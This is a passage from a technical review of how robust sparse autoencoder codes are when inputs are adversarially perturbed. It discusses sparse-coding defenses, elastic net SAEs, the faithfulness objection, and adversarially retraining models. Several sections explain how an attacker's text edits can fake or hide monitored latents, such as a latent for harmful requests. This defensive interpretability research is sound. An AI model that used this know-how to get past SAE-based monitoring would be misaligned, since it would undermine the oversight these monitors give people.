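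Reconstruction can be very poor when many features share an activation. The earlier example had 64 equally strong, perpendicular features, each 12.5% as long as h. Certifying the code against pushes of 5% of h's length requires a λ of at least 10% of that length. At that minimum, each latent keeps only a fifth of its feature's strength, and the squared reconstruction error is 64% of h's squared length. If a gap of ε is enough, λ can be half as large and the error falls to 16%, which is still poor. In both cases, features weaker than λ disappear from the code.

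A developer could refit the active latents without the penalty to restore their values. But the bound above covers only the penalized code, and refitted values can jump when the set of active latents changes.

### Sparse coding as a defense for image classifiers

Researchers tested sparse coding as a defense before these certificates existed, and early results looked good. Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning*, found that images altered to fool ordinary networks didn't fool a classifier built on sparse coding. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied the locally competitive algorithm. They argue that competition between similar latents makes each one respond less to inputs that don't match its atom, so an adversary has to make more meaningful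 changes. Seung points out that they report the robustness of a classifier on top of the code, and that the code itself may still be sensitive.

*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) extends the idea to whole networks with a method called *deep pursuit*. It solves for the activations of all layers together, as one large sparse-coding problem, so that errors don't build up from layer to layer. This improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but the only attack tested took a single gradient step, which is a weak test.

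*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) tested its defense much harder. The defense is a front end that uses a dictionary of image patches learned by sparse coding, but it doesn't solve for codes at test time. It computes each patch's dot products with the atoms, keeps the 15 largest, discards any that an attack of the expected size could have produced, and passes on only the signs of the rest. With this front end, accuracy was 37% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 43% for an adversarially trained network. Under attacks limited by Euclidean length, accuracy was 60%, compared with 52% for the other network, which had been trained only against per-pixel attacks.

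Those figures may still be too high. For versions that kept one or two values per patch, raising the number of random restarts from 10 to 100 cut accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so more restarts might cut it further. The result is also better evidence about thresholds than about solving for a sparse code, because the front end encodes each patch in one pass.

Szeghy and colleagues tried a penalty related to the margin methods described earlier. It encourages a wide gap between the weakest active group of latents and the strongest inactive group. On MNIST, the penalty slightly improved accuracy under attack for two of their three methods and reduced it for the third. They say their theorem does not cover any of their experiments.

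The clearest setback came from *LCANets* (2022), which put a locally competitive layer at the front of image and video classifiers. In slides for the paper, Teti notes that attackers in earlier tests of sparse-coding front ends knew little or nothing about the sparse layer. When the team gave the attacker full knowledge, the layer was "not very robust". It still helped against natural corruptions such as blur, and it made adversarially trained networks more robust.

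Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, responded by using several such layers, this time to recognize three spoken words. Their accuracy figures with full-knowledge attacks, in percent, were:

| | No attack | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| One sparse-coding layer | 93.9 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Several sparse-coding layers | 95.0 | 41.4 | 56.7 |

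Dibbo and colleagues conclude that several layers make the network more robust, but a multi-step attack did less damage to their network than a one-step attack of the same size. The multi-step attack should do at least as much damage, and doing less is a common sign of gradient masking. The network's true accuracy under attack is at most 41.4%, and guessing among three words would give about 33%.

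### Do the conditions hold for language-model dictionaries?

The theorems give sufficient conditions, so a dictionary that fails them may still have stable codes. It just has no guarantee from this theory.

Making the atoms unit length is easy, but solving for the code exactly is harder. Seung needed about 200,000 updates to get close enough with 784 atoms, whereas the GPT-2 experiment by O'Neill and colleagues stopped after 100 updates with 16,896 atoms. Stopping early may help stability, because soft thresholding is slow to separate the latents of similar atoms. With atoms 5° apart and a step size of 0.5, 100 updates produce only about 17% of the final difference between the two latents. The resulting code is less sensitive but also less accurate, and the bounds above don't apply to it.

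Szeghy and colleagues assume that activations are exactly sparse, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, for example, left about 16% of the variance unexplained. The encoder gap was meant to avoid this assumption, since a developer can measure it on any activation. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps for dictionaries learned on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms has many more atoms close to entering the code, so its gaps may well be smaller.

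The theory fits worst on **incoherence**. A standard limit on how far apart directions can be implies that any 16,384 atoms in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.019. The table shows how many latents each guarantee allows at that value and at two average nearest-atom similarities that Korznikov and colleagues measured. The last column uses the simplest version of the Sulam certificate, which requires (s − 1)μ < 1.

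| Coherence μ | Most active latents, Szeghy and colleagues | Largest s, Sulam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.019 (lowest possible) | 17 | 52 |
| 0.112 (OrtSAE) | 3 | 9 |
| 0.354 (BatchTopK) | 1 | 3 |

The real limits are lower still, because the most similar pair in a dictionary is at least as similar as the average nearest pair. SAEs typically have 20 to 200 active latents, so even an ideal dictionary would often fail.

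The guarantee may still fail if the exact ηₛ replaces coherence. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular atoms for two concepts and a third atom halfway between them for their combination. No pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71, but a weighted sum of the three atoms with nonzero weights can equal zero, so η₃ is at least 1 and the guarantee gives no bound. Absorption tends to produce combined atoms like the third.

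The generalization theorem is also uninformative at this scale. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, 500 million training examples and λ = 0.1, its bound on the difference between the loss on training data and on new data is larger than the largest possible loss.

A bound for one activation at a time is more promising, because it doesn't depend on the worst group of atoms in the dictionary. A developer would solve for the code, find an s for which the gap exceeds ε, and compute the smallest singular value of the s atoms with the smallest gaps. The code can move by at most ε divided by that value. If 64 such atoms pointed in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the limit would be only about 1.2ε. But for Seung's digit, the learned atoms gave a factor of 6.3, while random ones would have given about 1.7.

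## Adding a quadratic penalty to stabilize the code

Penalizing the squares of the latent values discourages an optimizer from replacing one latent with another that has a similar atom. For two nearly identical atoms, the codes (0.90, 0) and (0.45, 0.45) have the same L1 penalty, but their squares sum to 0.81 and 0.405. The quadratic penalty therefore makes the even split clearly better, and a small perturbation moves the code only slightly away from it.

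Chaudhry and colleagues use this idea in the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE). The elastic net comes from statistics, where Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the L1 penalty with a quadratic one. The AEN-SAE also gives each latent its own L1 weight, so the loss for one activation is

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖²

Here λ₁ controls sparsity, wᵢ is the weight for latent i, and λ₂ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. The encoder is an ordinary one-pass ReLU encoder.

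### The quadratic term

Zou and Hastie show that adding the quadratic penalty is equivalent to solving an ordinary L1 problem with longer atoms. Each atom gets one extra entry, √(2λ₂), in a coordinate that no other atom uses, and the activation gets zeros in all the new coordinates. This moves the atoms apart by shrinking the cosine similarity between two of them from c to c/(1 + 2λ₂). With λ₂ = 0.01, atoms 5° apart behave as if they were 12° apart, and even identical atoms as if they were 11° apart.

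The penalty also shrinks the code. If a feature of strength f overlaps with no other, its latent gets the value

(f − λ₁wᵢ)/(1 + 2λ₂)

so the quadratic penalty adds to the shrinkage from the L1 penalty. Zou and Hastie undo the extra shrinkage by rescaling the solution afterwards. The AEN-SAE has no such correction, though at λ₂ = 0.01 the loss is only 2%.

### How training sets the L1 weights

The adaptive weights are there to reduce the L1 shrinkage, by penalizing established latents lightly and apparent noise heavily. The classical method solves the whole problem once, computes the weights from the solution, and solves it again. That is impractical for hundreds of millions of tokens, so Chaudhry and colleagues update the weights during training:

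1. After each batch, update a running average of each latent's value. With the settings for Llama 3.1 8B, this average mostly reflects the last 10,000 batches, or about 41 million tokens.
2. Compute a reference level, which is the mean of the running averages of the most active 5% of latents.
3. Divide the reference level by the latent's own average and take the square root. The result is wᵢ, with a minimum of 0.01 and a maximum of 10.

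All the weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 steps and then move gradually to their adaptive values. Without this delay, a latent that happened to start inactive would get a heavy penalty before it could learn anything.

With these settings, a latent at the reference level has a weight of 1, and one with a hundredth of that activity has a weight of 10. A weight of 0.01 would require 10,000 times the reference level, which no latent in the Llama SAE can reach because the reference is an average over about 6,550 of the most active latents. So the weights mostly increase the penalty on rare latents and do less to reduce it on common ones. The AEN-SAE still causes some shrinkage. In SAEs for Pythia-70M with an L0 of about 128, its reconstructions had 88% of the original activations' average size, compared with 95% for TopK.

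This matters for monitoring because a latent for a rare kind of harmful request would have a high weight. In the solved code, an inactive latent turns on only when its atom's match with the residual exceeds λ₁wᵢ. Like a higher threshold, a high weight therefore makes the concept harder for an attacker to fake but easier to hide.

Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, in an idealized limit, the weights separate real latents from noise. The penalty on noise latents grows without bound, and the L1 penalty on real ones vanishes. But without an L1 penalty, little keeps a real latent off when its concept is absent, so the theorem is about which latents the SAE uses across the whole dataset, not which ones are active on any one input.

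### A limit on how far the optimal code can move

The result most relevant to robustness treats the weights wᵢ as fixed. If z₁ and z₂ are the optimal codes for activations h₁ and h₂, then

‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (2√(2λ₂))

This guarantee holds for every dictionary, however much its atoms overlap, unlike the guarantees based on the encoder gap. In the proof, Δz denotes z₁ − z₂ and Δh denotes h₁ − h₂.

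1. At the optimum, the slopes of the loss balance, so Dᵀ(Dz − h) + 2λ₂z + λ₁s = 0. Here s is the slope of the weighted L1 term, adjusted for the rule that latents can't be negative.
2. Subtract this equation for h₂ from the one for h₁, and take the dot product with Δz. The L1 term is convex, so its contribution is never negative, and dropping it leaves ‖DΔz‖² + 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ Δh·DΔz.
3. The right-hand side is at most ‖Δh‖·‖DΔz‖, so 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖·‖DΔz‖ − ‖DΔz‖².
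4. The new right-hand side is largest when ‖DΔz‖ is half of ‖Δh‖, where it equals ‖Δh‖²/4. Dividing by 2λ₂ and taking the square root gives the bound.

*Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (2010) had already proved that the elastic net code is Lipschitz continuous in both the input and the dictionary whenever λ₂ is positive.

The bound on the code's sensitivity can still be large. On Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001, which gives a bound of about 35. A shift of 0.01 in a unit-length activation may therefore move the code by about 0.35, which could turn off a latent with a smaller value. Some dictionaries are this sensitive, since two active atoms 1.1° apart reach the bound.

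The figure of 35 assumes that training sums the squared error over the activation's entries, as the loss formula does, but the implementation may average it instead. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale Llama's activations to a length of 64 and report squared errors of 0.29 to 0.67. These are far too small to be sums, so they must be averages over the 4,096 entries. If the training loss also used averages, λ₂ would in effect be 4,096 times larger and the bound would be about 0.55. But the quadratic penalty would then shrink an isolated feature to about 55% of its strength, which could partly explain why the SAE reconstructs Llama's activations so poorly.

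**The trained encoder** has no such guarantee in either case. The theorem's proof covers only the code that minimizes the loss for each activation, even though its title refers to the encoder. The AEN-SAE predicts the code in one pass, so to get the guarantee, a developer would have to freeze the weights wᵢ and run an optimizer on every activation. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a stable target is easier for a one-pass encoder to learn. That is plausible, but they don't report the encoder's Lipschitz constant or how close its codes come to the optimal ones.

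### Is the L1 code discontinuous?

Chaudhry and colleagues describe the code without a quadratic penalty as "unstable and discontinuous" and argue that an encoder would need infinitely large weights to follow it. It can be unstable, but results on the same problem in statistics, where it is called the lasso, show that the code is usually continuous.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that every input has exactly one optimal code if the atoms are in general position. Roughly, this means that no atom lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through a few of the others or their negatives. Randomly drawn atoms satisfy this condition with probability one, even when there are more atoms than dimensions. Training from a random start probably preserves it, though near-duplicate atoms come close to violating it.

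*LASSO reloaded* (Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel, 2022) proves that the code has a finite Lipschitz constant around an input if the active atoms, together with any on the verge of becoming active, are linearly independent. The code therefore can't jump there, but it can still change steeply, because the constant grows as these atoms get closer to being linearly dependent.

Even when several codes tie for best, the set of best codes changes continuously with the input. Meng, Wu and Yang (2024) prove in *Lipschitz continuity of solution multifunctions of extended ℓ₁ regularization problems* that there is a constant κ such that, when the input shifts by a distance ε, every code that was best before the shift is within κε of one that is best after it. They assume only that the atoms span the whole space.

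The solver's code can still jump between nearby activations when several codes tie for the lowest loss. If two atoms are identical, the L1 penalty is the same however their total is split, so the solver might return (0.90, 0) for one activation and (0, 0.90) for its neighbor. A tiny change in settings can also create ties. In an example from Berk and colleagues with three atoms in a plane, the optimal code is unique at λ = 1, but infinitely many codes are optimal at every positive λ below 1. Adding a quadratic penalty with any positive weight λ₂ removes the ties because the loss then has a single minimum.

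The argument about encoders therefore holds in a weaker form. An encoder may need large, but not infinite, weights to follow a steep code.

### The grouping effect

A quadratic penalty makes latents with similar atoms turn on together and take similar values, which statisticians call the grouping effect. Zou and Hastie presented this as an advantage. In genetics, for instance, a researcher may want to find a whole group of related genes, but the L1 penalty tends to pick one of them more or less arbitrarily.

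The effect follows from the optimality condition in the proof above. For two active latents with equal L1 weights, subtracting one latent's condition from the other's gives

zᵢ − zⱼ = (dᵢ − dⱼ)·r / (2λ₂)

where r is the residual. The closer the atoms are, or the larger λ₂ is, the more equal the two values must be.

The table shows the tradeoff for two atoms 5° apart, with λ₁ = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1. The third column gives the size of the change in the code divided by the size of the push along d₁ − d₂ that causes it, while both latents are active. The last column gives the optimal code when only the first feature is present (h = d₁).

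| λ₂ | Theorem's bound | Sensitivity along d₁ − d₂ | Code for h = d₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 16.2 | (0.90, 0) |
| 0.0001 | 35.4 | 15.4 | (0.90, 0) |
| 0.001 | 11.2 | 10.6 | (0.78, 0.12) |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.6 | (0.53, 0.37) |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | (0.42, 0.40) |

At λ₂ = 0.0001, the penalty has almost no effect with these atoms. At 0.01, the code is about six times less sensitive and its support is more stable. In the previous section's example, where h was an even mixture of the two atoms, the push needed to turn off latent 2 grows from 0.04 to 0.24. However, latent 2 is now active at 0.37 when the input is d₁ alone.

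If both atoms represent the same concept, this grouping is harmless and probably useful, since the two latents no longer replace each other at random. If they represent different concepts, such as two neighboring days of the week, the code includes a concept that isn't in the input. The penalty can be larger without causing this error when the atoms are less similar. For atoms 60° apart, latent 2 turns on falsely only when λ₂ exceeds about 0.06.

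Grouping also makes the code less sparse and spreads a concept over several latents, so reading or editing one latent covers only part of the concept. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that if λ₂ is too large relative to λ₁, the codes become dense and hard to interpret. In their Pythia-70M tests, an elastic net without adaptive weights had more than 200 active latents per input.

The adaptive weights can counteract grouping. With unequal weights, the numerator in the formula above gains the term −λ₁(wᵢ − wⱼ). The latent that has been more active has the smaller weight and is penalized less, so it tends to replace its neighbor. This may be why the adaptive weights and the quadratic penalty worked better together than separately. Without the quadratic penalty, adaptive weights often collapsed the code, leaving almost no active latents.

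### Results against TopK

Chaudhry and colleagues first trained SAEs on synthetic data with 1,024 known atoms in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. All the atoms shared a common component, and its strength controlled how much they overlapped. With unrelated atoms, every method worked reasonably well, and the AEN-SAE explained slightly less variance. With strongly overlapping atoms and an L0 of about 32, the AEN-SAE explained 0.665 of the variance, compared with 0.547 for TopK, and 41% of its latents were dead, compared with 96.5% for TopK.

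The AEN-SAE's active atoms were also less prone to cancelling each other. Chaudhry and colleagues measured this with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between active atoms. It was about 21 for the AEN-SAE and 769 for the elastic net without adaptive weights. This is their most direct evidence that the method makes the optimal code more stable.

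They then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-70M and 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell below gives the result for TopK, then for the AEN-SAE. Coherence is the highest cosine similarity between any two atoms.

| | L0 | Explained variance | Dead latents | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 16.0 / 18.2 | 0.680 / 0.632 | 2.3% / 6.6% | 0.986 / 0.936 |
| Pythia | 32.0 / 33.9 | 0.760 / 0.719 | 13.9% / 1.3% | 0.989 / 0.963 |
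| Pythia | 128.0 / 127.5 | 0.904 / 0.854 | 12.0% / 3.1% | not reported |
| Llama | 32.0 / 34.5 | 0.505 / 0.199 | 88.0% / 55.4% | 1.000 / 0.585 |
| Llama | 64.0 / 68.8 | 0.580 / 0.400 | 80.2% / 45.0% | 1.000 / 0.862 |
| Llama | 127.8 / 125.8 | 0.656 / 0.469 | 80.3% / 39.3% | 1.000 / 0.989 |

The AEN-SAE explained less variance than TopK in every row, usually with slightly more active latents. The gap was modest on Pythia, where the best of three AEN-SAE runs at an L0 of about 32 explained 0.759 of the variance, nearly the same as TopK. The gap was much larger on Llama, where the AEN-SAE left 80% of the variance unexplained at the lowest L0, even though it had about 58,000 live latents and TopK had about 16,000. Chaudhry and colleagues reused all the Pythia settings except λ₁ for Llama, so more tuning might narrow the gap.

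The AEN-SAE usually had far fewer dead latents, and it required under 0.1% more computation. It also used its latents more evenly. On Pythia at an L0 of about 128, the most active tenth of the latents accounted for 86% of all activity under TopK and 48% under the AEN-SAE. But the TopK baseline lacked the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to keep latents alive, so the AEN-SAE's advantage over a normally trained TopK SAE is smaller than these results suggest.

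It's also unclear why fewer latents died. Chaudhry and colleagues say that training penalizes frequently active latents more, which leaves room for the others. But their formula gives frequently active latents smaller weights, so it penalizes them less.

At an L0 of about 32, the closest pair of atoms is less coherent under the AEN-SAE than under TopK. The factor 1/√(1 − c) for that pair falls from 9.5 to 5.2 on Pythia and from at least 44 to 1.6 on Llama. If training really used the summed loss, removing near-duplicate atoms would stabilize the optimal code more than the quadratic term itself does at λ₂ = 0.0001. The benefit shrinks as L0 grows, and on Llama the factor rises to 9.5 at an L0 of about 126.

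Results on a second measure were mixed. Chaudhry and colleagues computed each atom's similarity to its nearest neighbor and reported the 90th percentile. At an L0 of about 32, it rose from 0.329 to 0.628 on Pythia but fell from 0.313 to 0.143 on Llama. They count both changes as improvements, but lower similarity is better for stability, so the Pythia result counts against the AEN-SAE.

The Llama figure is hard to interpret because so many latents are dead. Atoms that training never uses may stay close to their random starting directions, and 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a nearest-neighbor similarity of only about 0.07. A large share of dead atoms can therefore make a dictionary look less coherent than the part in use.

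Chaudhry and colleagues leave human interpretability to future work. They didn't attack the SAEs or count how many latents switch when an activation changes, so their experiments don't show that the AEN-SAE is more robust than TopK.

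## What the autoencoder cannot fix when the model's activations move

The elastic net, like every other method so far, changes how an SAE encodes an activation but not the activation itself. But an attacker usually edits text, and that edit changes the language model's activation h. If the model represents the edited text differently, an accurate code has to be different too.

### The faithfulness objection

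This leads to an argument that training the SAE is the wrong place to look for robustness. It has three premises:

1. A text edit can change the code only by moving the activation from h to h + δ.
2. A faithful SAE describes the activation it receives, not the one that the original text would have produced.
3. Some edits move the activation along directions the model uses, so later layers respond as if a feature had appeared, vanished or changed in strength.

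When an adversarial edit to the input changes the model's activations, a faithful SAE's latents must change too. If they stayed the same, the SAE would misrepresent the new activations.

By construction, an SAE's code depends only on the activation h. Whether the code should describe the activation or the text depends on the SAE's purpose. Someone screening prompts may prefer latents that track the text's content even when an attack makes the model represent it wrongly, but someone auditing the model needs to know what it represents, including any mistakes.

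There is little evidence on how often attacks move the activation along directions the model uses. Li and colleagues use a framework that allows for such shifts. They assume that editing one token changes a text's true concepts by at least some minimum amount, so even a perfect code would change under their attacks.

Reconstruction error doesn't reliably show when a stable code is wrong. If the code is the same at h and h + δ, the reconstruction is too, and both errors can stay within r as long as the length of δ is at most 2r. At an explained variance of 0.84, the typical error is about 40% of an activation's typical distance from the average, so a shift of about 80% of that distance could leave the code unchanged without making the error unusually large.

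A similar dispute exists over methods that explain a model's output. *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness. Explanations of robust models are therefore robust without extra work. For other models, making an explanation more robust can make it less faithful. The paper proves this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages an explanation over noisy copies of the input. The theorem doesn't directly apply to SAEs, because an SAE describes an activation rather than explaining an output.

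*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations. That can't be true of every SAE, because one whose code is always zero is perfectly robust but explains nothing. The claim is more plausible for encoders that exaggerate small changes in the activation.

### Shifts that training can absorb

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the difference between their sensitivities puts a lower bound on how unfaithful the explanation is in the worst case. Making the explanation less sensitive can therefore also make it more faithful. In an SAE, this applies when a tiny shift in the model's activations carries a latent over its threshold or swaps one latent for another with a similar atom.

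One way to detect exaggeration is to compare the change in the code with the change in the activation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, describes a measure of this kind, which for an SAE could be

(‖z(h + δ) − z(h)‖ / ‖z(h)‖) / (‖δ‖ / ‖h‖)

For the toy encoder and the shift of (−0.06, 0.06) used earlier, this ratio is 1 under ReLU, 8 under JumpReLU and 12 under TopK. The activation is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the encoder. If an edit instead adds a new feature to 64 equally strong ones, all with perpendicular directions, the activation and an ideal code both change by 12.5%, so the ratio is 1. Training the encoder to suppress that change would hide a feature the model now represents.

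Training can make image classifiers too insensitive to changes in their input. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to attacks that change what an image shows without changing the prediction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that if no change within the training radius alters the correct label, these attacks need a larger radius.

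An SAE's training radius would have to be small enough that no perturbation within it could add or remove a feature the model uses. In the example with 64 features, removing one at full strength takes a shift of 12.5% of h's length, but removing one at a tenth of that strength takes only 1.25%. Training at a radius of 5% could therefore hide real changes in weak features. Training an SAE to rebuild the clean activation from a perturbed one carries the same risk.

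### What a linear probe can settle

Li and colleagues argue that their attacks mostly leave the model's own representation intact, because linear probes still detected the broad content of nearly all the altered texts. But a binary linear probe's output depends only on which side of a flat boundary the activation is on, so movement parallel to that boundary doesn't affect it. The feature it detects can even lose most of its strength without changing the output, as long as the activation doesn't cross the boundary.

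The setup probably also favored broad content, because Li and colleagues added "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the activation at the end, where the model is about to name the topic. When they let the models finish that sentence, the summaries sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the inserted token. This is further evidence that the topic survived, but not that the rest of the activation stayed the same.

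A probe is more informative when it detects the same concept as a particular latent. If a latent for harmful requests turns off while a probe for harmfulness stays positive, the latent has probably missed something still in h, although the probe could instead be relying on a correlated feature. Li and colleagues compared their probes with each text's strongest latents as a group, so their result can't show which changes were errors.

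Measuring the length of δ, the change in the model's activations, would help more. The code is public, so other researchers could repeat the attacks and compare how far they move each activation with how far an ordinary paraphrase does. If the attacks move the activations no further than paraphrases do but cause many more latents to switch on or off, the encoder is the more likely cause.

### Making the model robust instead

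If the model causes much of the problem, a developer could train the model adversarially and leave the SAE method unchanged. The same text edit should then move the activation less. The model may also use less superposition, which would reduce cross-talk between features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found that as superposition formed in small networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs. This happens because small overlaps between feature directions add up. Suppose the target feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who adds 0.05 of each of those 100 features makes an input change of length 0.5. Each addition raises the target's detector by only 0.005, but together they raise it by 0.5, as much as adding 0.5 of the target feature itself.

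Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether the effect also runs the other way. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, though it dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. They then trained new networks half on clean inputs and half on inputs that an attack had shifted by 10% of their vector length. These networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair of standard and robust networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust one.

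Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18, an image classifier, using versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained TopK SAEs on each version's activations, with k set to 8, 16 and 32. At the same k, the SAEs reconstructed activations from the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

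Another possible explanation is that the network's activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct with a sparse code even if the features overlap just as much. In Elimadi's adversarially trained versions of GPT-2 small, more robust models tended to have more of their activation variance concentrated in a few directions.

Gorton and Lewis also measured L0, the number of active latents, while attacking the classifier. At the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised L0 from 126 to 351, whereas a one-step attack raised it only to 128. If the attack makes the network represent more features, an SAE trained to keep L0 at 126 would hide the increase. But the attacked activations may also be unlike anything in the SAE's training data, in which case some of the extra latents could be errors.

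Reducing superposition may not remove every adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows, in toy models and vision transformers, that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it does not show that superposition is the only cause.

### Does robust training always reduce superposition?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They trained SAEs on many networks and calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

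F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one latent accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

Adversarial training increased F on easy tasks and reduced it on hard ones. In small image classifiers, F rose to as much as twice its original value when there were two classes and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs from ten classes, F fell by up to half in the early layers and increased up to fourfold in the deepest ones.

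This seems to conflict with Gorton and Lewis's results for the same architecture, but their networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes, which may have left less spare capacity. The studies also use different measures. Gorton and Lewis measure reconstruction error at a fixed k, while Bereska and colleagues use F, which measures how evenly activity is spread over the latents. Bereska and colleagues caution that F depends on the quality of the SAE and is useful mainly for comparisons. No one knows which pattern a large language model would follow.

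When robust training does reduce superposition, the model may be representing fewer features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy networks with 30 strong features, whose maximum value was 6, and 70 weak features, whose maximum was 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and no others at each of the four sparsity levels tested. The standard network kept every feature at the two sparsest levels.

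This result follows almost directly from the setup. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's, or roughly 1 with these settings, so an attacker could easily erase or fake any weak feature. For the same reason, robust sparse PCA drops features that an adversary can cancel. But an SAE is correct to leave out a feature that the model no longer represents, which is an important difference from an SAE that suppresses weak latents.

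### What retraining the model costs

The best evidence from a language model is Elimadi's later study of GPT-2 small. Elimadi trained several robust versions of the model, varying the attack radius (as a share of the average token embedding's length) and how much weight the loss gave to attacked text. The table shows the standard model and the four robust ones that passed Elimadi's check for gradient masking. The active latents are those that activate on the prompts about who gave something to whom.

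| Model | Loss increase under attack | SAE reconstruction error | Active latents | Score on comparing years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.64 | 1.153 | 1,601 | 0.671 |
| Radius 5%, weight 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.143 | 1,370 | 0.559 |
| Radius 7.5%, weight 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.130 | 1,266 | 0.500 |
| Radius 10%, weight 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.124 | 1,371 | 0.554 |
| Radius 10%, weight 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.126 | 1,182 | 0.442 |

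The models' scores on comparing years fell as they became more robust, although their accuracy on the giving prompts stayed above 99%. Reconstruction error improved less regularly. The model trained with a radius of 5% and a weight of 0.5 was about as robust as the one trained with a radius of 10% and a weight of 0.2, but the SAE reconstructed the second model's activations noticeably better. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit for the SAE without training the most robust model.

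Fewer active latents don't necessarily mean the model's computation is simpler. Elimadi also looked for circuits, which are sets of connections inside the model that reproduce its behavior on the giving prompts. The standard model needed 16,000 of its 32,491 connections to recover 95% of the behavior, while the most robust model needed 2,000. At 85% both needed 1,000, and at 70% the standard model needed fewer. These counts come from 200 prompts and a coarse set of circuit sizes, so only the large differences are reliable.

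Training the model against attacks can also fail. An early model trained from scratch against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step one. The later models started from the public GPT-2 checkpoint and trained on a billion more tokens, and doing the same for a large model would take much more compute. These models may not be protected against edited text. The attacks moved each token's embedding by at most about 10% of the average embedding length, while replacing a token usually moves it much further.

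An SAE trained on a robust model can still have fragile latents, because some latents are so close to the cutoff that even a much smaller shift would switch them on or off. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Elimadi attacked the latents of SAEs trained on robust models, so the benefit of model robustness for latent stability is unmeasured.

Retraining is also often impossible for an outside auditor, who may have neither the compute nor permission to change the model. An auditor with both would still be examining a modified copy instead of the model people use. At the two sparsest levels in Elimadi's toy experiment, an auditor who examined only the robust network would have missed 70 of the 100 features that the standard network represented.
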